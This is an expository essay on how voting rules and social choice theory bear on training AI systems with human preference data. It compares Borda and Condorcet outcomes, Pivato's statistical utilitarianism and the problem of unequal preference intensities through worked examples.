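# Noisy crowd rankings, voting rules and the utilitarian optimum in AI training

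## Rankings, voting rules and the data that train AI systems

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one collective decision. Its basic tool is the voting rule, which takes each person's ranking of some options and returns a winner. The theory developed around elections and committees, but it now also applies to artificial intelligence, because the companies that build chatbots train them partly on people's judgements about which of several responses is better. Those people often disagree, and the training merges their judgements into one standard of good behaviour.

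A ranking shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly, so it is not obvious that any voting rule will pick the option that does the most good in total, counting everyone's gains and losses. This question is much older than AI. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a points system for elections in a memoir printed in 1784, and the Marquis de Condorcet argued for head-to-head majorities a year later. In the same period, Jeremy Bentham argued that one could weigh and sum pleasures and pains, and Pierre-Simon Laplace later applied probability theory to voting.

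### From comparisons to a trained model

The best-known method for training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect comparisons from people and fit a reward model to them, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they have the language model produce responses, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

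Raters, also called annotators, compare the responses. Most work for specialist data companies, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, with a tie in the middle. An early interface at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no tie.

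So raters do give a rough indication of how strong their preferences are, but Lambert reports that developers commonly keep only which response won. Meta tried to use the strength ratings for Llama 2 by training the reward model to give a wider gap in score where raters had marked a stronger preference. It dropped this method for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. Without the ratings, the data records only which of two responses the rater preferred, and both may have been wrong.

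Some raters rank a longer list instead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of three responses becomes three comparisons, and a ranking of five becomes ten.

To get from comparisons to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the score of response $y$, the chance that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

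$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{e^{r(y)} + e^{r(y')}} = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores give even odds. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To fit the reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. They do this by minimising the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$ over all comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response that won and $y^-$ the one that lost. If B and R are the only responses and 60 of 100 raters prefer B, the best fit puts B ahead of R by $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41. Only the difference between scores has meaning, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

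The reward model is usually a language model with a modified output, so it can also score responses that no rater saw.

This procedure gives B and R one score each, although 60 people disagreed with 40 about them. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it assumes that there is a common truth about how good each response is, that raters are interchangeable, and that their disagreements are noise around that truth. This seems fine for the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it is much harder to defend where raters want different things, for instance from an answer about politics. In such cases, fitting a reward model settles the dispute between raters by some voting rule, which under idealised conditions is the Borda rule. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that this happens whether or not the designers acknowledge it.

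That is roughly why researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human values, took up voting theory. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers were improvising when they decided whose judgements to collect and how to combine them, although social choice theorists had studied both questions for decades.

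RLHF is now only one of the ways developers train a language model after its initial training on text. For mathematics and code, they can reward answers that a program has checked, without human raters. Language models also supply many of the comparisons that people once made. Nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance between human and AI feedback in their latest models, but Lambert says these companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. AI feedback does not remove the problem of disagreement. In one common version, a language model judges responses against a written list of principles, and Conitzer and colleagues observe that someone has to decide who gets a say in what goes on the list.

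### Utility and voting rules

An alternative is one of the options that people rank, such as one of several responses to the same prompt. An ordinal ranking lists a person's alternatives from best to worst, without showing how much better each one is than the next. A utility is a number for how good an alternative is for one person, and the gaps between utilities show how much better one alternative is than another. Suppose two people have utilities of 10, 9, 0 and 10, 1, 0 for the same three responses. Their rankings are identical, but getting the middle response instead of the best one lowers the first person's utility by 1 and the second person's by 9.

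Write $u_i(x)$ for the utility of alternative $x$ to person $i$. With $n$ people, average utility is

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(x),$$

and the utilitarian optimum is the alternative for which $W$ is highest. The average makes sense only if a unit of utility means the same for everybody. Since $n$ is fixed, the alternative with the highest average also has the highest total, so "total welfare" and "average utility" pick out the same winner.

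Voting rules use only the rankings. A scoring rule gives points for each place in a ranking, never fewer for a higher place than for a lower one, and chooses the alternative with the most points in total. Plurality voting and the Borda rule are both scoring rules. Plurality voting gives one point for first place and none for any other place. With $m$ alternatives, the Borda rule gives $m-1$ points for first place, $m-2$ for second, and so on down to 0 for last.

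The Borda rule also ranks alternatives by their average share of pairwise wins. An alternative in first place on someone's ranking stands above $m-1$ others, one in second place stands above $m-2$, and so on, so its points from that person equal the number of pairwise comparisons it wins with that person. Adding these points over all $n$ people and dividing by $n(m-1)$ gives the alternative's average share.

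Condorcet's approach instead compares alternatives by majority vote. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other one in a head-to-head majority vote, and a Condorcet-consistent rule chooses the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Many rules are Condorcet-consistent, including the Copeland and Kemeny rules. The Copeland rule ranks alternatives by how many head-to-head votes they win. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that agrees with the most individual pairwise preferences.

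A Condorcet winner need not exist. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three alternatives, in which 4 voters rank them A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A. The majorities form a cycle, in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three voting rules elect three different winners from these ballots. Borda elects C, with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, a Condorcet-consistent method, ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle and elects B.

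The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more alternatives, the only voting rule that meets all of the following conditions is a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings and return a consistent collective ranking. It must place A above B when everybody does. Its ordering of A and B must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Theorists generally respond by relaxing the independence condition, which the Borda rule violates.

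### The 60/40 example

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate this with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Scaled up to 100 raters, with responses B, R and G in place of the colours, the profile looks like this:

- 60 raters rank B, then R, then G.
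- 40 raters rank R, then G, then B.

Under the Borda rule with 2, 1 and 0 points, R wins with 140 points. It gets 1 point from each of the 60 raters and 2 from each of the 40. B gets 2 points from each of the 60, for a total of 120, and G gets 1 point from each of the 40, for a total of 40.

Head-to-head votes give a different winner. B beats both R and G by 60 to 40, so B is the Condorcet winner, and every Condorcet-consistent rule must choose it.

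| Response | Borda points | Votes against B | Votes against R | Votes against G | Average share of pairwise wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 140 | 40 | – | 100 | 70% |
| B | 120 | – | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| G | 40 | 40 | 0 | – | 20% |

Under Copeland, B has two majority wins, R has one and G has none. Kemeny returns the ranking B, R, G, which agrees with 220 of the 300 individual pairwise preferences. The ranking R, B, G agrees with 200.

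The Borda winner depends on whether G is included. Without G, a first place earns 1 point and a second place 0, so B beats R by 60 to 40, although nobody has changed their mind about B and R, and no rater prefers G to R. With G included, 40 raters rank it between R and B. R finishes two places above B in those rankings, which is worth 80 points in all, while B finishes one place above R in the other 60, which is worth 60. Borda in effect treats a gap of two places as twice as large as a gap of one. That could be a fair guess about how much the 40 raters dislike B, or an accident of which third response was on the list.

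The result depends on how many raters belong to B's camp and on how many points a middle place earns. Suppose a share $p$ of the raters belongs to B's camp. R then averages $2-p$ points per rater and B averages $2p$, so B needs more than two thirds of the raters to win under Borda but only more than half to be the Condorcet winner. The two approaches disagree when $p$ is between one half and two thirds. Borda also assumes equal steps between places. If a first place instead earns 1 point, a middle place $s$ and a last place 0, then with 60 raters in B's camp and 40 in R's, B has 60 points and R has $40 + 60s$, so R leads when $s$ exceeds one third. Plurality voting, where $s = 0$, elects B.

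Real preference data are messier than this example. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list the main differences from an election. The alternatives are all the responses a model might give, each rater sees only a small sample of them, and the raters may not be typical of the people who will use the system. Developers also need to score responses that do not exist yet, while an election only has to find a winner among the candidates who stood. The example ignores these differences and has 100 people rank every alternative, so that only the conflict between the rules remains.

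Maura-Rivero and colleagues find R's victory counterintuitive and argue that a language model should return B, because a majority ranks it first. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers. Nobody ranks R last, while 40 people rank B last. Halpern and colleagues also report the classic complaint that such rules give bland answers an advantage.

Those arguments concern representation and compromise, whereas a utilitarian would ask whether people are better off on the whole with R or with B. G is ruled out because every rater prefers R to it. Let $a$ be the average utility that the 60 raters gain from getting B instead of R, and $b$ the average utility that the other 40 lose. B is the utilitarian optimum if $60a > 40b$, that is, if $b < 1.5a$, and R is the optimum if $b > 1.5a$. The rankings show only that $a$ and $b$ are positive, so telling which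 response is better from rankings alone requires a further assumption about how strength of preference varies from person to person.

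## Total welfare when strength of preference is unknown

Comparing the gains of the 60 raters with the losses of the 40, as in $b < 1.5a$, assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing in both groups. Economists have argued about this since the 1930s. Some think it is meaningless to compare one person's utility with another's. Others think such comparisons have right answers that nobody can know. Still others put everybody on the same scale by convention. These positions have very different consequences for whether a voting rule can come close to the best outcome.

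### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Suppose each of the 60 raters gains 1 from getting B instead of R, and each of the 40 loses 2. R then has the higher total welfare, since the losses from choosing B add up to 80 and the gains to only 60. But if utilities can't be compared between people, we could equally well multiply all the utilities of the 60 by ten. Their rankings would stay the same, and so would the relative sizes of each person's own gains and losses, but B would now have the higher total, with gains of 600 against losses of 80. Both descriptions would be equally correct, so there would be no fact about which response has the higher total, and nothing for the Borda rule or a majority vote to approximate.

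Measuring each person's utility more precisely would not help. The economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when the voting rule can use everyone's exact utilities, as long as stretching or shifting one person's scale never changes the outcome.

*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen, 2015) attributes to Arrow the claim that comparisons of welfare between people are meaningless, and also discusses a weaker objection from the economist Roger Myerson. Myerson pointed out that nobody can choose between being one person in one situation and being somebody else in another. Economists usually learn about preferences from choices, so they can't make these comparisons in the usual way. But this shows at most that it is hard to know how people's welfare compares. Lionel Robbins, whose writings in the 1930s did much to turn economists against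 such comparisons, later admitted that people make them in everyday life.

Some voting theorists favour majority rules because these seem to need no comparisons between people. Clifford Hildreth objected in 1953 that a majority vote does compare people, since it sets the number who gain against the number who lose. Lehtinen disagrees with both sides, because he thinks the comparison belongs in the description of how well off people would be under each alternative, not in how a rule counts ballots. A theorist can write down a set of comparable utilities, work out how people with those utilities would vote under each rule, and see which rule most often elects the alternative with the highest total. The theorist tests every rule on the same utilities, so the comparison between people favours none of the rules.

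This seems right as a defence of using total welfare to judge voting rules. It doesn't help anyone find out which of two responses is better for an actual group of people, and Lehtinen agrees that we can't get reliable information about that. He calls the idea of postulating utilities for the voters in the 2000 US presidential election "preposterously misguided". He is somewhat reassured by his own simulations, in which he drew utilities at random and found that changing how people's utilities were scaled relative to one another hardly affected his conclusions. But those conclusions are about how rules perform over many random electorates, and they can hold even when a change of scale reverses the right answer in a particular dispute, as the factor of ten did above.

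The best-known convention is relative utilitarianism, for which Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens gave an axiomatic justification in 1999. It assigns each person's worst alternative a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1, scales the others proportionally between them, and chooses the alternative with the highest total. The economist Peter Hammond thought it "almost perverse not to make the weights equal". The philosopher James Griffin objected that people's actual utilities don't all span the same range. The convention gives the same range to someone who would barely notice the difference between the best and worst responses as to someone whose future depends on it.

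The 0-to-1 convention also makes the result depend on which alternatives are on the list. Arrow gave an example with three people. Two of them have utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, and the third has 1 for B, 0.5 for A and 0 for C. B wins by 2.8 to 2.5. If C drops out, each person's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 again, and A wins by 2 to 1. Lehtinen replies that nobody's feelings about A and B changed when C disappeared, so B is still the better alternative and the voters have only lost the means to express this. That is a good reply for someone who thinks real strengths of preference lie behind the numbers, but someone who defines comparability by the 0-to-1 scale can't make it, because they have no measure of preference strength other than the rescaled numbers.

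### Averaging over unknown intensities

Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, assumes that there is a correct way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, but that the decision maker does not know it. He suggests that this ignorance may not matter much in a large population. Treating everyone's preferences as equally strong overcounts some people and undercounts others, but these errors should roughly cancel if the strength of people's preferences is unrelated to what they want.

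Pivato credits the economist Abba Lerner with an early argument of this type. Lerner argued in 1944 that an equal distribution of wealth maximises expected total utility even if nobody knows who gets the most out of money, as long as each extra dollar is worth less to a person than the last. Pivato observes that "total ignorance" about people's utilities supports Lerner's conclusion only when it is turned into specific assumptions about probabilities, and Pivato's own theorem also needs such assumptions.

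Write person $i$'s utility on the shared scale as $c_i u_i(a)$. Here $u_i(a)$ is the utility of alternative $a$ on the person's own scale, and $c_i$ is a positive number, the person's intensity, which converts it to the shared one. Average utility is then

$$W(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,u_i(a).$$

The decision-maker does not know the intensities and sees only a noisy version of each person's own-scale utility, $v_i(a) = u_i(a) + \varepsilon_i(a)$. The error $\varepsilon_i(a)$ includes both poor measurement and people's mistakes about what would be good for them. The decision-maker ignores intensity and chooses the alternative with the highest $V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i(a)$.

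Pivato makes the following assumptions:

- The intensities are independent of one another. Each has an expected value of 1 and a variance of at most $\sigma_c^2$.
- For each alternative, the errors of different people are independent, with an expected value of 0 and a variance of at most $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. The errors are also independent of the intensities.
- For each alternative, the average of $u_i(a)^2$ over the population is below some constant $M^2$.

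He needs no other assumptions about the own-scale utilities. They can be fixed in advance, and the population can consist of rival camps, as in the 60/40 example. One person's errors about different alternatives may also be correlated. Errors that push many people's judgements in the same direction would violate the second assumption, which is a separate problem from unknown intensity.

The proof is short. The difference between the true average and the observed one is

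$$W(a) - V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[(c_i - 1)\,u_i(a) - \varepsilon_i(a)\Big].$$

Every term in the sum has an expected value of 0. Since the terms for different people are independent, their variances add, which gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[W(a)-V(a)\big] = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[u_i(a)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(c_i) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon_i(a))\Big] \le \frac{M^2\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}{n}.$$

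By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a random quantity falls more than $t$ away from its expected value is at most its variance divided by $t^2$. Let $\delta$ be the shortfall in average utility that the decision-maker is willing to accept, and set $t = \delta/2$. Then

$$P\Big(|W(a)-V(a)| > \tfrac{\delta}{2}\Big) \le \frac{4\,(M^2\sigma_c^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}{n\,\delta^2}.$$

This covers one alternative. With $m$ alternatives, the chance that at least one estimate is off by more than $\delta/2$ is at most the sum of the $m$ separate chances (the union bound), so the right-hand side grows by a factor of $m$. Now suppose that no estimate is off by more than $\delta/2$. Let $\hat a$ be the alternative with the highest $V$, and $a^*$ the utilitarian optimum. It follows that

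$$W(\hat a) \ge V(\hat a) - \tfrac{\delta}{2} \ge V(a^*) - \tfrac{\delta}{2} \ge W(a^*) - \delta,$$

so the chosen alternative falls short of the best by no more than $\delta$. To keep the chance of a larger shortfall down to $p$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{4m\,(M^2\sigma_c^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2)}{p\,\delta^2}.$$

*Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules* (Pivato, 2016) gives the formula in this form. The 2013 draft has 8 in place of $4m$ because its proof applies Chebyshev's inequality only to the best alternative and the one that looks best. But which alternative looks best depends on the errors, so the bound has to cover every alternative.

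Suppose there are three alternatives with own-scale utilities between 0 and 1, so that $M = 1$. Let $\sigma_c^2 = 0.25$, which means that people's intensities typically differ from the average by about half, and let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 0.05$. To come within 0.1 of the best average utility with 95% probability requires

$$n \ge \frac{4 \times 3 \times (0.25 + 0.05)}{0.05 \times 0.1^2} = 7{,}200.$$

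Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, so it is very cautious. If the errors in the averages roughly follow a normal curve, about 700 people would be enough. Halving the acceptable shortfall raises the Chebyshev bound to 28,800 people, and having 100 alternatives instead of three raises it to 240,000.

The spread of intensities contributes 0.25 of the 0.30 in the brackets, and it could be much larger than in this example. If one person in a thousand cares a hundred times as much as each of the others, then $\sigma_c^2$ is about 8.1 after scaling intensities to average 1, and the bound rises from 7,200 to about 196,000. A sample of a few hundred might include none of these people, even though each of them affects the total far more than anyone else does.

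Relative utilitarianism fits into this model as an estimate. If we shift each person's true utilities on the shared scale so that their worst alternative has a utility of 0, and then divide by the resulting utility of their best alternative, $c_i$, we get a $u_i$ that runs from 0 to 1. Here $c_i$ is the person's true range, the difference in utility between their best and worst alternatives. Somebody can therefore add up the 0-to-1 utilities without accepting the claim of Griffin's opponents that everyone has the same range, as long as they believe that the differences in range average out. If people report their 0-to-1 utilities honestly, the same formula with $M = 1$ gives the sample size. If they only rank the alternatives, someone also has to guess a utility for each place in the ranking.

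### When intensity goes with preference

Pivato assumes that everyone's intensity has the same expected value, whatever they prefer. In the part of the 2013 draft on scoring rules, he explains that people with some rankings therefore cannot have systematically stronger preferences than people with others. He adds in a footnote that assuming equal expected values involves no loss of generality, because one can multiply each person's utilities by their expected intensity and start again. This is mathematically correct, but the decision-maker would then have to observe the rescaled utilities, which requires already knowing who can be expected to care more.

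A simple identity makes it possible to see what goes wrong without this assumption. For any population,

$$\text{mean}\big(c\,u(a)\big) = \text{mean}(c)\times\text{mean}\big(u(a)\big) + \mathrm{Cov}\big(c, u(a)\big).$$

The left-hand side is average utility on the shared scale. The product on the right is the result of ignoring differences in intensity. The covariance is positive if people who care more tend to like $a$ better than others do, and negative if they tend to like it less. Under Pivato's assumptions, it approaches zero as the population grows. But if intensity and preference are correlated, the covariance does not shrink as more people take part.

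In the 60/40 example, suppose everyone's own-scale utility is 1 for the response they rank first, 0.5 for the middle one and 0 for the last. With equal intensities, B averages $0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$ and R averages $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.7$, so R is the utilitarian optimum. If the two camps instead have average intensities $c_{60}$ and $c_{40}$, B averages $0.6\,c_{60}$ and R averages $0.3\,c_{60} + 0.4\,c_{40}$. B is then better when $0.3\,c_{60} > 0.4\,c_{40}$, which means the majority's average intensity is more than a third higher than the minority's.

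| Intensity of the 60 | Intensity of the 40 | Average utility of B | Average utility of R | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.76 | R |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | R |
| 1.11 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |
| 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.64 | B |

The rankings and the overall average intensity of 1 are the same in every row. In the last row, the covariance adds 0.12 to B and takes 0.06 from R, which turns R's lead of 0.10 into a deficit of 0.08. A difference in intensity of this size between two camps seems plausible.

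People within a camp can differ in intensity by any amount, because only the camp's average enters the result. One of the 60 may care fifty times as much as another. In a large population, then, the theorem removes the need to compare individuals, but one still has to compare groups of people who want different things. Treating the groups as equally intense also compares them, with a ratio of 1. Whether a rough comparison is good enough depends on the margin. If the camps were 50/50 instead of 60/40, B's supporters would have to care more than twice as much as R's before B became the better response.

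*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case where the assumption of equal group intensities would fail badly. A company builds a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college, and trains it on its customers' preferences. It asks them whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so the company trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This makes the answers slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money to go to college.

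Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the students lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it changes average utility by $-0.8 + 2 = +1.2$, although 80% vote against it. With only two alternatives, the Borda rule and majority voting agree, and both hide the grant. Relative utilitarianism also hides it, because it scales every student's utilities from 0 to 1, which gives hiding an average score of 0.8 and showing 0.2. In the identity, $u$ is $-1$ for the 80% and $+1$ for the 20%, with intensities of 1 and 10. The average intensity is 2.8 and the average of $u$ is $-0.6$, so their product is $-1.68$. Adding the covariance of 2.88 gives the total of $+1.2$.

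If the 20% gained 2 instead of 10, all the students would vote as before, but hiding the grant would now be right, because the average change would be $-0.4$. So we can't tell from the votes which situation we are in. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method that receives only comparisons, even an unlimited number, can always rank the alternatives correctly by average utility.

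The premise fails here because preference and intensity have a common cause, not because of bad luck in sampling. Having little money makes a student want the information and also makes it matter more to them. Cases like this are probably common where an answer affects people's health, income or legal position. A disagreement over chatty or terse answers seems more likely to satisfy the premise, since there is no obvious reason for one side to have much more at stake. Pivato accepts that independence between voters is empirically false and says that his results extend to voters with weak correlations. But that extension covers people whose intensities move together by chance, and it does not correct for one side having more at stake on average.

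### Asking people how much they care

The obvious remedy is to ask people for strength of preference instead of rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people reported their utilities, and developers fitted scores to the reports by least squares, the scores would converge to the average utility. This would work even if the developers didn't know who gave which report. In the Pell Grant case, the developers would get $+1.2$, and the chatbot would mention the grant.

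The result assumes that people report their preferences on a shared scale, which an ordinary rating form does not provide. A wealthy student who is irritated by information about a grant may tick "strongly prefer the other answer", and so may a student who has no other way to pay for college and gets an answer that leaves the grant out. Pivato notes that an honest and accurate ballot with scores from 0 to 1 reveals a person's utility function except for one multiplying factor, which is the intensity of their preferences. The strength ratings that Meta collected for Llama 2 have the same limitation.

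Such ratings still help compare the alternatives within each person's own scale. In the 60/40 example with equal intensities, R is the better response only if the 60 place it more than a third of the way up from G to B. Unlike rankings, ratings could show whether the 60 do this, but they can't show whether the 60 care more than the 40.

One could ask people how much they would pay to get their way, but although a dollar is the same unit for everybody, it is worth more to someone who has few of them. In the Pell Grant case, high-income students could easily outbid the others, so asking this would make the answer worse. Other researchers infer strength of preference from behaviour. They assume that someone who chooses inconsistently cares less, which holds only if everybody turns utility into choice in the same way.

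People can also reveal how much they care by whether they take part. Pivato cites a 2012 result by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that if voting is voluntary and takes some effort, people with weaker preferences stay at home, and a simple majority vote then maximises total utility. Paid raters reveal little this way because they judge whatever prompts they receive.

If individuals can't report their intensities, a developer could instead estimate them for groups. Let $q_g$ be group $g$'s share of the population, $\bar c_g$ its average intensity and $\bar u_g(a)$ its average own-scale utility for $a$. If intensity is unrelated to preference within each group, then

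$$W(a) = \sum_g q_g\,\bar c_g\,\bar u_g(a).$$

This corrects the error that the covariance measures. For students with opposite preferences about the Pell Grant, the weights need not be precise, because any ratio above 4 to 1 leads to the same decision. Evidence about how many low-income students would miss out on college without the grant could well establish that the ratio is that high. For elections, Pivato similarly suggests surveying a representative sample to estimate how utilities vary in the population before choosing a voting rule. He accepts that for some populations none of the rules he studies is suitable.

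Weighting has practical and moral difficulties. The developer has to know which group each rater belongs to, but training usually pools the raters' answers anonymously, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. Somebody also has to set the weights, and each group has an incentive to lobby for a higher one. Many people will object that everybody's vote should count the same. The mathematician Donald Saari, for example, argues that certain balanced sets of rankings should produce a tie, because this treats each voter's preferences equally. Lehtinen answers that a tie is the wrong result if one of the voters has much more at stake than the others. A utilitarian has to side with Lehtinen, because equal weights maximise total welfare only when the stakes are equal on average.

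### The incentive to exaggerate

If strong preferences count for more, people have a reason to claim that theirs are strong. Scaling everyone from 0 to 1 puts a limit on this but doesn't remove it. Lehtinen works through what would happen in Arrow's example. A voter who thinks strategically considers, for each alternative $j$, the expected gain

$$E_j = \sum_{k \ne j} p_{jk}\,(u_j - u_k),$$

where $p_{jk}$ is the chance that this voter's ballot decides between $j$ and $k$. C has no chance of winning, so only $p_{AB}$ matters. The two voters with utilities of 1 for A and 0.9 for B have an expected gain of $0.1\,p_{AB}$ from supporting A and a loss of the same size from supporting B. They therefore give A the full score and B nothing. If the third voter does the same in favour of B, then A wins by 2 to 1, although B has the higher total utility, by 2.8 to 2.5. The two voters gain 0.1 each from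 this and the third loses 0.5. Matías Núñez and Jean-François Laslier found a similar pattern in their model of large electorates, where the best strategy is to give every alternative either 0 or 1.

Raters can also change the winner by misreporting their rankings. In the 60/40 example, R wins under the Borda rule by 140 points to 120. Suppose that 21 of the 60 raters in B's camp falsely put R last, behind G. R drops to 119 points and B wins with 120. The other camp can't counter this by lowering B, because its members already rank B last. With equal intensities, B's win lowers average utility from 0.7 to 0.6. If the majority's intensity is more than a third higher than the minority's, B's win raises average utility instead. B's camp gains in both cases, so misreporting is not evidence that its members care more.

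Lehtinen is more optimistic about strategic voting in general. In his simulations, it made the alternative with the highest total utility win more often under the commonly used rules he had studied. He argues that this happens because strategic votes tend to go to broadly supported candidates, and because how strongly people feel affects whether they vote strategically. He concedes that the random electorates common in such models probably offer more opportunities for strategy than real ones do. It is unclear how much of this applies to AI training, where a rater who sees two responses at a time has little idea which others could win.

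Nuñez and Pivato (2019), in *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, add a little randomness to voting rules to encourage honest ballots. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, implies that with three or more possible winners, every non-random rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a false ballot. For any ordinary voting rule, Nuñez and Pivato construct a random one that gives people a reason to vote truthfully and, in a large enough population, almost always picks the same winner. Pivato explains that in effect each voter gets a small chance of being a "random dictator", whose ballot alone decides. A false ballot would then hurt the voter who cast it. In a large population, a voter may reasonably think their ballot is even less likely to tip the ordinary count, so they have little to gain from lying. The random rule does have a tiny probability of producing a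 bad outcome.

This looks like a good way to deal with dishonest ballots, at least for people who understand the mechanism and believe that the organisers will carry it out. It does not show how strongly people prefer an option. A student who would gain 10 from the Pell Grant information and a student who would lose 1 would each choose what they prefer if they were dictator, and their honest ballots would not show the difference in strength. Pivato also mentions his own strategy-proof method, based on a mechanism in which people pay when their report changes the outcome. Payments can elicit strength of preference honestly, but they measure it in money, so they favour people who have money to spare.

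Even with honest and comparable reports, some people would not want strong preferences to count in full. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Suppose 5 out of 100 users are so hostile to another religion that any neutral answer about it lowers their welfare by 25 units each, while the other 95 gain 1 unit each from such answers. Suppressing the answers gives the higher total welfare, by 125 to 95. One can accept this result, exclude hostile preferences, or cap the intensity of anyone's preference. Excluding or capping preferences at least partly abandons total welfare as the standard. The level of the cap can also change the outcome. If nobody could count for more than five times as much as a person in the majority, the neutral answers would stay, by 95 to 25, and the chatbot would still mention the Pell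 Grant, by 100 to 80. With a cap of three, it would hide the grant again, by 80 to 60.

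## The Borda rule as an estimate of total welfare

Pivato's averaging argument requires a numerical estimate, even an inaccurate one, of how much each person values each alternative. Rankings contain no such numbers, so whoever counts the rankings has to assign a number to each place. The Borda rule uses equally spaced numbers. How close its winner comes to the utilitarian optimum depends on the typical gaps between people's utilities for alternatives in neighbouring places.

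### Scores as expected utilities

Suppose a person's utilities for three responses are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. On average, their favourite has a utility of 3/4, their second choice 1/2 and their last choice 1/4. A particular person might have utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, so using the averages as estimates would get all three wrong. But these errors have an expected value of 0, and if different people's errors are independent, they mostly cancel in a large population.

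To put this more generally, number the places from the bottom, so that with $N$ alternatives place 1 is the last and place $N$ the first. Let $s_k$ be the expected own-scale utility of whatever a person ranks in place $k$, and suppose that it is the same for everybody. If person $i$ ranks alternative $a$ in place $k_i(a)$, we can estimate average utility by

$$V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{k_i(a)}.$$

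This is simply the average score of $a$ under a scoring rule that gives $s_k$ points for place $k$. The estimate differs from true average utility by

$$W(a) - V(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[c_i\,u_i(a) - s_{k_i(a)}\Big].$$

If intensities average 1 and are unrelated to preferences, every term in the sum has an expected value of 0, so the estimate is unbiased. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance of utility in place $k$, and $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of intensity. The term for someone who ranks $a$ in place $k$ then has a variance of

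$$\sigma_k^2 + \sigma_c^2\,(s_k^2 + \sigma_k^2).$$

With uniform utilities, three alternatives and $\sigma_c^2 = 0.25$, this is at most 0.19. For 1,000 people, the error in a response's average therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.014. In the 60/40 example, scores of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 give R an average of 0.60 and B 0.55, so the gap of 0.05 is several times larger than the typical error.

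Adding the same constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes the winner. Scores of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 therefore produce the same winner as Borda's 0, 1 and 2.

### The best scores for a given population

Pivato traces the practice of judging voting rules by total utility back to Laplace, who in 1795 anticipated a result about the Borda rule that other theorists proved much later. Weber (1978), in *Comparison of Public Choice Systems*, found the Borda rule markedly more effective than plurality voting at representing voters' preferences when there are three or more candidates, and essentially as effective as any voting system can be when there are many. According to Pivato, Weber showed that the Borda rule is the best scoring rule for a large population if utilities are independent and uniform. With three alternatives, Weber found that approval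 voting, where people mark every alternative they approve of, does slightly better. It can do so because approval ballots contain information that rankings leave out. Someone who approves of their middle alternative probably values it more than someone who doesn't.

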